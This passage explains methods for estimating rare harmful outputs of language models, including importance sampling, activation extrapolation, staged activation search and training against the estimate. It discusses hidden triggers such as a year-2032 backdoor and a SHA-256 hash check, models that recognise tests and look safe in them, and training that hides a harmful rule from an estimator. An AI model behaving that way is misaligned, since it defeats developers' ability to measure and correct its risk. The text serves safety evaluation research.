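The methods for a fixed query find rare answers but do not search for rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always choose the most likely next token, the inputs vary at random, and a "failure" is an input that makes the model choose one particular token. They tested transformers of one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, and used about four billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

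Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a target token. In importance sampling, a program searches for inputs that produce the token and weights each one by how often it would occur naturally. In activation extrapolation, a program runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or the model's final scores, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate without finding any failing inputs.

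One version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 real activations yield 100 million artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Knight and Leveson found that the same kind of assumption failed for separately written programs.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and both did better than random sampling. But importance sampling has to find failing inputs to count them, so in the hardest cases it faces the same search as an ordinary adversary. Wu and Hilton use SHA-256, a hash function with a 256-bit output, to illustrate the advantage of avoiding this search. Someone who sees that a model checks for a particular hash can treat the hash's bits as coin tosses and estimate that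 a random input will produce it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without finding such an input.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and inputs again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which developers would not have. Without this adjustment, searches over inputs often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. The method that recombines activations never gave zero, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

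Their own method searches activations in stages. At each stage, it keeps the states closest to producing the target token, makes new variations of them, and raises the standard. If one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The estimates were less biased but more scattered than the recombination method's, and they depended on how well a fitted curve described the model's real activations. Which method did better depended on how heavily mistakes were penalized. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

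### Training against the estimate

Developers can also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate, provided they can calculate how each weight affects the estimate. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalises adversarial training. When the estimate comes entirely from failing inputs that a search has found, lowering it amounts to training on those inputs. Developers can also train against failures that no adversary has produced if the estimate comes from extrapolated activations.

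*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An adversary might be unable to write a convincing input from that year. But the model might compute a score for how strong the evidence for 2032 is, and do harm once the score passes a threshold. In that case, an estimator could extrapolate from the scores seen on ordinary inputs and assign a nonzero probability to crossing the threshold, which training could then aim to reduce.

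A model trained to lower the estimate can also keep any risk that the estimator misses. Suppose that a model fails once in a million uses and the estimator can detect 99 per cent of that risk. If training removes everything the estimator detects, the estimate falls to zero, while the true rate is still one in 100 million. Training might also hide the harmful rule from the estimator instead of removing it, as it might with attacks on activations. Developers would need a second estimate, made by a different method that they never used in training, to check whether the real risk had fallen.

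Hilton has since proposed the "matching sampling principle" as a formal definition of mechanistic understanding of a network. Roughly, an explanation of the network should let someone estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Wu and others in 2026 that comes closer to this for wide networks with random weights, where calculations without any samples can outperform sampling even for some rare events. Those networks are untrained, and their inputs come from a simple mathematical distribution. Extending the method to trained language models is much harder.

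### Failures that give no warning

Which failures these methods can predict depends on why the failures are rare. One of the two hypothetical assistants that each fail once in 20 million requests has the same tiny chance of failing on every request, so it is nearly impossible to catch by choosing inputs. But its risk comes entirely from how it samples its answers, so an estimator that looks for unlikely answers could detect that risk from a single request.

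The other assistant fails only on one odd type of request. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly contain none of that type, and every measured p would be zero. Even if the assistant also had ordinary near-failures, a line through them would forecast a different kind of failure. In the worked example, the line forecasts that the highest p among 100,000 requests is 1.7 per cent. If one request in 100,000 instead contained a trigger with a p of one half, a test of 1,000 requests would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it, and the forecast would be about 30 times too low.

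A model that misbehaves at random could belong to either group. If the randomness comes from sampling its answer, the risk shows up in its output probabilities. If the model instead decides by a calculation on the input, such as a hash, each input either triggers the failure or does not, and there are no near-failures. The same is true of hidden triggers that the model checks for exactly. A model that can recognise tests may also show a very low p in every test, and extrapolating from those results predicts only how it would behave in more tests.

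These methods can estimate risk without a failing input, but the adversary must still produce near-failures of every kind that matters. Its queries must resemble those that users and attackers will send, and somebody must be able to describe the harmful behaviour well enough for a program to score it. The adversary can vary dates, wording, tools and other circumstances and measure whether p, the probability of the harmful behaviour, rises, even if every answer is harmless. If p rose from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the adversary would know where to look next.

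Even an accurate estimate applies only to the distribution of inputs it was calculated for. Someone who planted the SHA-256 rule using the hash of a text they already had could make the model fail on the first attempt, however rarely it fails on random inputs.
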